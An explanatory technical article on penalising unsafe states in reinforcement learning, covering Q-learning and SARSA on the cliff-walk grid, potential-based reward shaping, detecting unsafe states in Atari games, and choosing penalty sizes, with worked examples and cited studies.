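# Penalising unsafe states in deep reinforcement learning: reward penalties as a safety constraint in Atari-style games

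## What it means to penalise an unsafe state

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It can also learn behaviour its designer never wanted, because the reward covers only what the designer thought to include. For example, a game-playing program that earns points for speed will run through a pit if that is the fastest route. The simplest remedy is to subtract reward each time the program enters a state the designer has declared unsafe.

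### Agents, rewards and values

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, and then receives a numerical reward r and the next state s'. The usual mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

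The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, say). Usually the sum is discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Discounting shrinks distant harm as much as distant gain, so a pit the agent will fall into 100 steps from now weighs little against a prize it can take at once.

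Most of the methods relevant here estimate returns in advance. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

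Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates that function from experience. After every step the agent corrects one entry in its table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a' available in the next state, and the step size α sets the size of each correction. The part in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better one, which includes a reward the agent has actually received. The first time the agent steps into a pit, only the action that led directly into it looks worse. If every action in that state is bad, the state before it starts to look worse too, and so on back along the route. To learn about actions it does not currently favour, the agent must sometimes try them. It commonly does this by acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimate.

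A table works for a small grid but not for a screen full of pixels, because the agent would almost never see the same screen twice. The deep Q-network, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one Q-value per action. It trains on examples drawn at random from a replay buffer, which stores past experience.

DeepMind tested the network on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, and these games became a standard benchmark. The agent usually receives the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and converted to greyscale, so that it can detect movement. It has at most eighteen actions, which combine joystick positions with the fire button. Its reward is the change in the game score since the last step. In many of these games, losing a life does not reduce the score but leaves less time to earn points.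 An agent that falls into a pit therefore learns only that pits reduce the points it can still earn, which may be a weaker lesson than the designer intended.

### The penalty as a price

To strengthen the lesson, the designer changes the reward. Write P for the penalty, given as a positive number. The modified reward is

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') − P if s' is unsafe,
r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') otherwise.

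Each entry into an unsafe state is a violation, and each violation subtracts P from the agent's reward. The penalty changes only the reward, so the agent runs the same learning algorithm as before. To compare agents with different penalties, the designer also records the task score, which is the return without the penalty.

The formula subtracts points for a violation but does not forbid it, so an agent that maximises its return will enter an unsafe state whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty takes away. Suppose a gem worth 10 points lies at the bottom of a pit from which the agent can climb out. With a penalty P of 4, the best policy is to go in and take the gem, for a net gain of 6 points. With P at 15, the agent stays out until it meets a level where the gem is worth 20. The same reasoning applies when a violation is only a risk. If a running jump earns 1 point and ends in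 the pit one time in twenty, a penalty of 15 subtracts 0.75 points per jump on average, so the agent still jumps, and about one jump in twenty ends in a violation.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a version with no gem. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching either place ends the episode. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the episode sooner and loses 1 point instead of 2. The goal becomes the better choice only when the reward for the unsafe state is below −2. (*ROSARL* replaces the reward at the unsafe state, whereas the formula above subtracts from it, but the two are equivalent when the ordinary reward there is fixed.)

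Unlike a penalty, a constraint rules violations out or caps them, however large the reward for committing one. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two forms. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a reward for the task and a separate cost for safety, and the designer can cap expected violations by limiting that cost. The other form acts directly on the agent's choices. A shield, which is a component outside the agent, removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose one, or a monitor replaces the agent's unsafe action with a safe one before it is carried out. In the gem example, a shield at the edge of the pit would remove the unsafe move whether the gem was worth 10 points or 10,000.

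Nangue Tasse and colleagues prefer a single well-designed reward to a separate cost function. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that the limits used in practice are often loose enough to allow an unacceptable number of violations. Their theory also shows that a penalty can act much like a prohibition, because above a certain size, which depends on the environment, the best policy makes the probability of a violation as small as it can be. That probability is still not zero where chance can push the agent into an unsafe state, and a real agent may not have learned the best policy.

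### Walking along a cliff

A standard textbook example shows how much the effect of a penalty depends on the algorithm that learns from it. An agent moves on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. In the notation above, r is −1 and P is 99. Rewards are not discounted.

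The shortest safe route goes up one square, along the edge and down into the goal. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. The route along the top row takes 17 steps, for a return of −17, so in theory the edge route is better by 4 points.

The textbook trains two agents on this grid for 500 episodes, both with ε at 0.1. The Q-learning agent learns the correct values for the edge route but keeps falling off when it tries to follow it. A tenth of the time it picks one of the four directions at random, so every step beside the cliff carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. The route has eleven such steps, counting the start, so the agent falls on about one attempt in four. Its average return while it explores is around −50, far below the −13 it estimates for the route.

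The other agent uses SARSA, whose name spells out the items it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its update differs from Q-learning's in one place:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

Here a' is the action the agent takes next, including random slips. A Q-learning agent evaluates a square on the edge using only the best next action, so the low value of stepping off the cliff doesn't affect its estimate. A SARSA agent's next action is the step off the cliff one time in forty, which lowers its estimate for the square. The expected loss is at least 2.5 points per step along the edge, or about 27 points for the whole route, compared with 4 points for the detour through the top row. The SARSA agent therefore learns the detour and collects more reward during training than the Q-learning agent.

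SARSA stays away from the edge only because it accounts for its own random exploratory actions. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both agents end up taking the path along the edge.

Raising the −100 penalty for a fall would not change the route that the Q-learning agent prefers. It learns the best route for an agent that never slips, and that route runs along the edge whether P is 0, 99 or a million. Even when P is 0, a fall wastes steps because it sends the agent back to the start. The size of the penalty does affect the SARSA agent, because it takes into account the falls that its exploration will cause.

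This matters for Atari because the deep Q-network is built on Q-learning and takes the same maximum over next actions, so its estimates describe a player who will never make a random move. Q-learning does account for random moves imposed by the environment, because they affect the rewards and next states from which the agent learns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also train a Q-learning agent on a grid with a lava square, where a random move overrides the agent's choice one time in four. In that setting, the agent's estimates include the risk of walking close to the lava.

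### Why a safety penalty is not shaping in the strict sense

Researchers often call penalties "reward shaping". Hamilton and colleagues, for example, use the term for one of their training set-ups, which gives the agent a negative reward whenever it breaks at least one safety constraint. In an older and narrower sense, reward shaping means extra reward that helps the agent learn the original task faster, and it should not change which policy is best.

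A reward function often fails to express what its designer intended. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are free of this fault. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each transition the term

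F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The best policy then stays the best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* after the paper, show the fix on a toy version of the bicycle problem without discounting. A flat bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction makes circling more rewarding than reaching the goal. If the potential rises by 3 with each such move instead, moving back loses 3, and a full circle adds no extra reward.

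The proof rests on a cancellation. Add up the extra terms along a route of T steps, each with its discount, and every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The second term depends only on where the agent started. The first goes to zero in an endless task, provided the potentials are bounded. In an episodic task it has to be removed explicitly, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual convention of setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. Under these conditions, the shaping changes each optimal Q-value from Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

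The second half of the theorem covers extra rewards that do not fit the formula. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that reproduces the theorem, states that for any such reward there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it. An extra reward can therefore break the formula and still do no harm in a particular environment. The −100 at the cliff is an example, since the best route is the same with and without it.

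A designer writing a safety penalty in the potential-based form would naturally set the potential to −P in the pit and 0 everywhere else. Stepping into the pit then adds −γP to the reward. Stepping out on the next move adds +P, which is worth γP after one step of discounting and so cancels the penalty. If falling into the pit ends the episode, there is no penalty at all, because terminal states must have potential zero. In both cases the potential does not deter the agent in the long run, as the theorem implies.

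Such a potential can still influence how the agent learns. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora showing that, in tabular Q-learning, adding potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as the agent picks its actions by comparing their values within a state. A low potential around a pit therefore acts as a set of low starting values, which can steer an inexperienced agent away until enough experience has overwritten them.

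Unlike potential-based shaping, a safety penalty is meant to change the optimal policy. If the task reward alone would send the agent through a pit, the designer wants the best policy to go round it, so the penalty must not be cancelled by an equal reward when the agent leaves the pit. The theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy therefore no longer applies, and the agent is not guaranteed to do the original task well, or at all. If the only route to the goal runs past a pit and the agent sometimes slips, a large enough penalty P makes standing still the best policy.

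## Deciding which states are unsafe and detecting them

Before setting the size of the penalty, the designer needs a test for whether the agent has entered an unsafe state. Researchers usually run Atari games in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which gives the agent the new screen, the change in score and the number of lives left after each step. The games do not include a safety test, so the designer has to write a rule that uses this information to label each state safe or unsafe.

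Deciding which states are unsafe can take judgement. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots sharks and has to come up for air. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) allows the agent to surface only with six divers on board, with at least one diver and less than 16 units of oxygen, or with less than 4 units of oxygen. Surfacing at any other time, running out of oxygen and taking a hit are all violations. The game lets the player surface with one diver and plenty of oxygen, but Goodall and Belardinelli count this as unsafe because it makes the game harder than it needs to be.

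A game's manual is a reasonable place to look for hazards. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) automates the search with a language model that extracts advice from the official Atari manuals. A second module uses the advice to attach extra rewards to events in the game, so the method still depends on detecting those events.

### Lives, score and pixels

Goodall and Belardinelli took their labels from *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), in which Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built tests from the life counter, the score and the screen's pixels. The console's 128 bytes of memory would have been a more direct source, since they hold almost the entire state of the game, but Giacobbe and colleagues found them difficult to interpret even for simple rules.

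A life-counter test fires when the number of lives is lower than it was one step earlier. It takes a line or two of code, because ALE reports the number directly (as `info["lives"]` in Farama's current documentation). However, it can't distinguish between causes of death. In Seaquest, the counter drops by one whether the player takes a hit, runs out of oxygen or surfaces without a diver. The test also misses hazards that don't cost a life, such as the cars in Freeway, which only knock back the chicken crossing the road.

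A score test detects unsafe states from a pattern in the rewards. In Boxing, a player who takes 100 hits is knocked out, so the test adds up all the negative rewards and triggers when the total reaches −100. This works because nothing else in Boxing lowers the score. In a game with two ways to lose points, the same test could not distinguish between them. The test can also miss hits. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames and receive the total score change over those frames, so if the agent lands one punch and takes another in that time, the two cancel out. The designer should read the score before the training code changes it, since many programs clip every reward to the range from −1 to +1.

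Some hazards cannot be identified from either number. In Assault, a shooting game, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and the player loses a life just as they would if an enemy hit them. Giacobbe and colleagues detect overheating by checking for particular pixel colours in particular places on the screen. In other games, they track an object's position. They describe pixel tests as the most laborious and error-prone kind. A test for a purple bar in the lower right corner will fail if the bar changes colour on a later level, or if something else purple passes through that corner.

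Newer tools replace pixels with the positions of objects. *HackAtari* (2024) builds on OCAtari, a toolkit that lists the objects in a game. HackAtari lets the designer change the reward at every step, for instance to encourage peaceful play in a shooting game. By 2025 it offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). It creates them by altering the console's memory, so it cannot change anything not stored there, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo.

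*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. These versions provide the positions and velocities of objects as named variables, and the designer can edit the rules and rewards in the source code. The paper suggests, for example, punishing the agent for throwing punches. A pit test in such a game can simply compare the character's height with the platform's.

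However, JAXtari reproduces the games' behaviour without copying the console exactly. Delfosse and colleagues checked the rules, including those for collisions, against the original manuals and played the two versions side by side, but they warn that small differences still prevent an agent trained in one version from transferring directly to the other. A designer who wants results for the original game therefore has to check in that game that the test triggers at the right place.

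### What agents trained on score alone do

Giacobbe and colleagues used their tests to audit trained agents. They wrote 43 safety properties, each defining a set of states the agent must never enter. They tested every property on seven agents, which covered five learning algorithms, including the deep Q-network. They give the number of games as 31 in one place and 30 in another, and a shorter version of the paper reports 42 properties, 31 games and six agents.

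Each agent played from 30 starting points, which the researchers created by letting the game run without input for a varying number of frames. The games and agents were otherwise deterministic, so these 30 runs covered everything an agent could do in that set-up. An agent satisfied a property only if it violated it in none of the 30 runs.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Analyses (43 properties × 7 agents) | 301 |
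| Analyses in which the agent satisfied the property | 72 (24%) |
| Properties that every agent violated | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfied | 4 |
| Correlation between safety and score | 0.69 |

Some of these failures are partly due to how strict the properties are. An agent that loses one life in five minutes of play violates "never lose a life", and one Bowling property requires a strike on every throw. But strictness does not explain why every agent overheated its gun in Assault, which it could have avoided by not firing for a moment.

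Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time, which is hard to square with their own results. One deep Q-network agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every one of its 30 runs. Even the agent with the most safe runs, trained with an algorithm called IQN, violated 21 of them every time. (A single violation makes a run unsafe, so these figures don't show how often violations happened within a run.)

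Safer agents tended to score higher, which is unsurprising in games where losing a life leaves less time to earn points. But the correlation was 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Adding a shield that blocked unsafe actions raised scores only slightly on average. The researchers suggest that ordinary training does not remove the violations because an agent that learns only from the score gains little by avoiding them.

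All of these agents learned from the game score alone, with no penalty for entering the states that the researchers later labelled unsafe. The audit therefore shows what an unmodified reward leaves out, but provides no evidence on how well penalties work.

### Where to put the penalty

In Assault, the agent can keep its gun from overheating by holding its fire as late as one frame beforehand. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if, for every violation, the agent still had a safe strategy at most 10 frames earlier. Ten frames last a sixth of a second, which is two or three decisions for an agent that acts every fourth frame.

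In Bowling, by contrast, the throw that causes the ball to miss all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss. Suppose the gap is 200 frames, or 50 decisions. The main difficulty is that Q-learning passes values back one step at a time, so the effect of a penalty at the miss has to travel through about 50 steps in which the agent's actions made no difference before it reaches the throw. Discounting is a smaller problem, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty keeps about 60% of its size when discounted back to the throw.

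Pits can cause the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, a character who steps off the top platform falls to his death. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) notes that the emulator keeps accepting actions during the fall, although none of them has any effect. When the paper treated each jump or fall as one long action, agents reached the same success rate in about 2% of the time. This change simplified every jump as well as every fatal fall, so the speed-up doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier failure signal.

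*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls states like those in mid-fall "irrecoverable". Every possible sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a violation, though the state is not a violation itself. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea that allows for chance. From a dead-end, the agent reaches a bad ending with probability 1, whatever it does. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the agent receives a signal at the bad ending but none at the dead-end, which may come much earlier.

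Looking a short way ahead is not always enough to find these states. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot beside a conveyor belt that leads to a pool of acid. The acid is more than two squares away, so a robot that checks only the next two squares steps onto the belt and then cannot get off.

In a game with pits, the designer can penalise the pit, its edge, or the first state from which a fall is unavoidable.

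The pit itself is the easiest unsafe state to detect, especially if the agent loses a life by falling, and labelling it requires no knowledge of how the game works beyond the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* takes this approach. The engineer lists only the violations, and the agent learns to predict several steps ahead, which works only if the violation follows within those steps. If a fall lasts 10 decisions, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty's effect at the edge by about 10%. The best policy will usually stay the same, but an agent that learns one step at a time will take longer to find it.

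Penalising the states at the edge of a pit can change behaviour that a penalty for falling in cannot. In the cliff example, the Q-learning agent preferred the route along the edge however large the penalty for falling. If the agent also loses 1 point each time it enters one of the ten squares directly above the cliff, the return for the edge route falls from −13 to −23. A route one row higher takes 15 steps and returns −15, so the Q-learning agent now prefers it.

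However, the edge itself is not unsafe. An agent that walks along it without slipping is still penalised, and if the only way to the goal runs along the edge, the agent is penalised for doing its task. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) argues that the states next to a dead-end are the most important ones to flag, because they may offer the last chance to act. That is a good reason to warn a doctor, who can respond without incurring a penalty. An agent penalised for entering those states will learn to avoid them, even when it has a good reason to enter. The designer should also count edge penalties separately, so that they do not inflate the number of violations.

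If the designer penalises the first state from which a fall is unavoidable, the penalty comes immediately after the decision that caused the fall, and an agent that stays on the platform never receives it. The designer has to know where that state is, but can search for it with an emulator by saving the game and returning to it later, as Giacobbe and colleagues do for their shield. Starting from a recorded fall, the designer goes back a few frames at a time and tries other actions until the character survives. One survival proves that the fall was still avoidable at that point. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that it was unavoidable, because 18 actions allow almost 1.9 million possible sequences of just five decisions.

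An agent can also learn to recognise dead-ends, but the learned detector makes errors. In *Medical Dead-ends*, the values learned in a small grid world flagged one safe corner as a dead-end and missed some real dead-ends.

Several recent papers try to get earlier warnings from vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a written description. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) points out that simulators usually report a cost only once a collision has begun. In one run with a simulated racing car, the model's danger score rose several steps before the collision. But a later paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), reports safety gains "without anticipation", and another, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), concludes that a score of this kind measures the set of captions used to compute it instead of the hazard. In an Atari game, where the graphics are simple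 and the designer can look up or observe the rules, an explicit test for unsafe states is easier to check than such a score.

For most pits, it is best to penalise the agent when it starts to fall, if the designer can detect that moment reliably. Otherwise, penalising the loss of a life is a safer choice than penalising the agent at the edge.

### Missed falls, false alarms and double counting

Missed detections make the average penalty smaller than the designer intended. If the test misses a random share of falls, the average penalty per fall is P multiplied by the share it detects. For the pit with a gem worth 10 points and a penalty of 15, missing more than a third of falls brings the average penalty below 10, and entering the pit for the gem becomes the best policy again. A test that always misses one particular pit is worse, because the agent never receives a penalty there.

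False alarms push the agent away from safe states. Suppose a test for Montezuma's Revenge fires whenever the character drops below the top platform. It will catch every fall, but it will also fire when he climbs down the ladder. The route to the key in the first room leads down that ladder, so the agent would be penalised every time it went to fetch the key. To avoid this, the test also has to check that the character is not on a ladder or rope.

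Double counting happens when the test fires at every decision during a fall instead of once. With a penalty of 15 and a fall lasting 10 decisions, the agent loses 150 points and the log records ten violations. The agent also receives a larger total penalty for falling into a deep pit than a shallow one, even if it loses one life in either case. Goodall and Belardinelli deal with a related problem in their estimates of future cost. They stop adding up costs at the first violation, as if the game ended there, so the total should never exceed the cost of one violation.

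A designer can catch most of these errors before training starts:

1. Write down every way the character can fall, and decide which falls count. Include the exceptions, such as ladders, ropes and drops that the character survives.
2. Use one signal for each fall. If the penalty applies at the start of the fall, do not apply it again when the character loses a life.
3. Run the test on every frame, using the original colours and the unmodified score. A sign of danger that appears for only two frames can vanish between one decision and the next.
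4. Make the test fire only on the change from safe to unsafe. Reset it once the character is back on solid ground or the next life has begun.
5. Check for missed detections by playing the game and falling into every pit, both by walking and by jumping. Giacobbe and colleagues published a script that logs violations while a person or a random agent plays. Even if the test catches 50 falls out of 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.
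6. Check for false alarms by playing without falling. Use every ladder and rope, stand on every edge, and make every safe drop.
7. Compare the number of alarms with the number of lives lost. If every fall costs one life, more alarms than lost lives means false alarms or double counting. Watch the recording of any life lost without an alarm, to see whether the test missed a fall or the character died some other way.

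## Setting the size of the penalty

A penalty that is too small won't stop the agent from going through the pit, and one that is too large may make it give up on the task. We can work out both limits from one small example.

### Two routes to a goal

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 20 for reaching the goal. The short route to the goal takes 4 steps, but on the last step the agent has a 10% chance of falling into a pit, which ends the episode. The long route takes 10 steps and has no risk. There is no discounting.

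The long route is worth 20 − 10 = 10 points. On the short route, the agent pays for 4 steps, collects the 20 points nine times in ten and loses P one time in ten. On average, the short route is therefore worth

0.9 × 20 − 4 − 0.1P = 14 − 0.1P.

The long route is better once P exceeds 40. With P at 39, the best policy takes the short route every time and falls on one attempt in ten, as it would with no penalty.

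Now reduce the chance of a fall to 1%. The short route is worth 15.8 − 0.01P, so P has to exceed 580 before the agent takes the detour. A smaller risk needs a larger penalty, because the penalty counts only in proportion to the chance of paying it. If f is the chance of a fall, the agent takes the long route when

P > 6/f − 20.

The 6 is the points the agent saves by skipping the detour, and the 20 is the goal reward, which it loses anyway when it falls. If the risk of falling is above 30%, losing the goal reward deters the agent without any penalty.

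The upper limit on P comes from the case where the long route is closed and the agent can stop at the start for a return of 0. At 10% risk, the short route has a negative expected return once P exceeds 140, so the best policy is to stop at the start. A designer who wants the agent to take the long route when it is open and the short route when it isn't has to set P between 40 and 140.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, write that penalty methods in general have the same two failures, producing either overly conservative policies or persistent violations unless they are carefully tuned. They have a reason to stress this difficulty because they are introducing a rival method, but the example shows that it is real.

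Choosing a penalty is harder when it has to work for several levels. Suppose one level has a pit with a 1% risk of a fall and a detour around it, and another has a pit with a 10% risk and no detour. The agent takes the detour on the first level only if P is above 580, and it attempts the second only if P is below 140, so no single penalty gives both results. Arguably none should, because a designer who thinks a fall is bad enough to justify a six-step detour around a 1% risk has little reason to accept a 10% risk on the next level. A designer who still wants both results has to give the two pits different penalties or change the other rewards.

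Changing the other rewards is often the easier fix. The detour is unattractive only because its six extra steps take away 6 points. If the step cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the long route is worth 15 and the short one 16 − 0.1P. The lower limit at 10% risk drops from 40 to 10, and the upper limit rises from 140 to 160. Designers often add a step cost just to make the agent hurry, so it makes sense to check whether a smaller one would be enough before raising the penalty.

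### Large penalties for rare falls

A large penalty for a rare event makes the return very noisy. With P at 580 and a 1% chance of a fall, the penalty costs the agent 5.8 points per attempt on average. But the agent never loses 5.8 points. It loses nothing on 99 attempts and 580 on the hundredth. The standard deviation is

580 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 58,

which is ten times the average.

This noise makes it hard to learn anything else about the route. Suppose the agent is comparing two versions of the short route, both with a 1% risk, and one is a step shorter and so worth 1 point more. To measure that difference with a standard error of half a point, the agent needs about 32 attempts at each version without a penalty and about 28,500 with a penalty of 580. The penalty increases the loss from a fall by a factor of 30, from 20 points to 600, and the number of attempts needed grows with the square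 of that factor.

A fixed step size is also a problem, because it makes a Q-learning agent's estimates depend mostly on recent experience. If the whole route is treated as one choice and the step size is 0.1, each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. After a long run of safe crossings, the estimate for the short route is close to 16. A fall then returns −584, which lowers the estimate by 60 to −44. After 22 more safe crossings, it is back above 10, and the short route again looks better than the long one.

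The agent makes those 22 crossings only when it explores. If it picks a route at random one time in ten, it tries the short route about once in 20 episodes, so it stays away for roughly 440 episodes unless it falls again. Then it goes back to the short route until the next fall. Doubling P to 1,160 raises the number of crossings from 22 to 29, which only delays the return. A smaller step size would average over more attempts but slow learning everywhere.

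However large the penalty is, an agent learns nothing about it until it falls. If each crossing carries a 1% risk of a fall, about 37% of agents will make their first 100 crossings without falling.

### A penalty for any task reward

The limits in the two-route example depend on the reward for reaching the goal, but a designer may want one penalty that works for many tasks in the same environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe regardless of the task rewards. Here, a policy is safe if it keeps the probability of a violation as low as the environment allows. In their setting, entering an unsafe state ends the episode.

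Their 2023 paper gives this formula for the reward at an unsafe state:

min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C }

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards the agent can receive for a step. D, the diameter, is the longest average episode length under any policy, excluding policies that might never finish. C, the controllability, reflects how much the agent's choices affect the probability of a violation. The proof requires C to be no larger than the gap in that probability between the safest policy and a less safe one.

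The formula is a worst-case version of the two-route calculation. An agent that takes a risk can gain at most the difference between the best and worst reward on every step of the longest episode, which is (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D. Taking the risk may raise the probability of a violation by as little as C. The expected penalty then rises by only C times the full penalty, so the formula divides by C.

In the earlier *ROSARL* example, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. The longest route has two steps, so D is 2. Nothing happens by chance, so C is 1. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 0, the formula gives −2, which is the threshold the example needs. The range has to include zero because if both ends were −1, the formula would give −1, which is too weak.

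In the two-route example, rewards run from −1 for an ordinary step to 19 for the step that reaches the goal. D is 10 and C is 0.1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2,000, although one just above 40 in size is enough. At a 1% risk, the formula gives −20,000, while the threshold is 580. The formula's penalties are so large because they must work for every possible task in that reward range, including one that gives 19 points on each step of a long and risky route. A designer who knows the task can use a far smaller penalty, and the noise calculation above is a good reason to do so.

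The 2023 paper also claims that with any weaker penalty the best policy is unsafe for all task rewards. This looks too strong, because in the two-route example a penalty of 50 is far weaker than the formula requires, and the best policy still takes the safe route. If the reward for the safe goal is greater than anything the agent could gain by risking the pit, the agent needs no penalty. A weaker penalty is only guaranteed to fail for at least one task reward. The group's 2024 poster gives lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value. It states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in large environments.

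In practice, the agent estimates a penalty while it learns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that needs no tuning. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty.

The rule adapts to the scale of the rewards but doesn't divide by anything like C, so the penalty can be too small when the risk is low. In the two-route example, the true state values range from 11, one step along the long route, to 19, one step before the goal. An agent with accurate estimates would set the penalty at 8 and keep taking the short route. If its estimates had started at zero, the penalty would be 19 or somewhat more, which is probably still below 40 and far below 580. An unlucky run of falls could reduce the lowest estimate and so raise the penalty, but a designer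 shouldn't rely on that.

The experiments are more encouraging than this example. In the 2023 paper, the researchers varied the reward for entering the lava in their grid world from −5 to 0. When the reward was too close to 0, the agents learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early. Stronger penalties slowed learning. The penalty that the agent estimated for itself gave a reasonable balance between safety and learning speed.

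The researchers then varied how often a random move replaced the agent's choice. Without random moves, a fairly small penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. As random moves became more frequent, the agent estimated a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still rose, because it started next to the lava and a random move could push it in before it had moved away.

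A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The researchers added their penalty estimate to TRPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. They compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that treat safety as a separate cost, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, both with the cost limit set to zero. The three baselines earned high returns but kept colliding with hazards, and their short episodes suggest they took risky routes to the goal. The agent with the estimated penalty had a much lower failure rate.

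It also had a lower return. The researchers attribute this to the task reward, which the robot earns by moving towards the goal, and report that the agent could still complete the task. They also describe its policies as very risk-averse. A cost limit of zero is unusually strict for the two constrained methods, and the researchers note that earlier work often allowed a cost of around 25. The result therefore shows that a penalty can do well when the designer wants no violations, but it gives little evidence of how the methods compare at more common limits.

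### When there is no chance involved

Setting a penalty is much easier in a deterministic environment. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty is then always enough, and that raising it further does not change which policies are best. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps.

The proof distinguishes policies by whether they ever enter a doomed state, the irrecoverable kind described earlier. A policy that never enters one never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on P. Entering one makes the penalty certain, so once P is large enough, every policy that does so is worse than the best safe policy. Raising P further does not change the agent's choice.

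The size of P that guarantees this depends on how long the agent can put off the failure. Leaving aside a term for the step on which the agent becomes doomed, the threshold is

P* = (B − V_min) / γᵀ.

Here B bounds the reward the agent can collect between becoming doomed and failing, V_min is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy, and T is the longest time to failure. A delay of 50 decisions raises the threshold by about 65% when γ is 0.99, but multiplies it by nearly 200 when γ is 0.9.

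One of the paper's examples resembles a pit: a robot drives on a shelf and breaks if it goes over the edge and hits the floor. The reward function is deliberately bad, taking points from the robot while it drives on the shelf and giving it points while it falls. If a reward shrinks to about 37% of its value for each second of delay, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a fall of one second, 39 for three seconds and 295 for five. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first. This is another reason to penalise the start of a fall.

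In this example, as γ approaches 1 and the horizon lengthens, the minimum penalty falls at first and then slowly rises. A higher γ gives the penalty more weight in earlier decisions, but it also gives more weight to the points that the robot loses by staying on the shelf.

The same paper shows how much the other rewards matter, using a simulated satellite that fails if it drifts too close to the planet or too far away. The discount factor γ is only 0.6, so the penalty for a failure nine steps ahead counts for about 1% of its full size.

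| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, plus a fuel cost | 136 |

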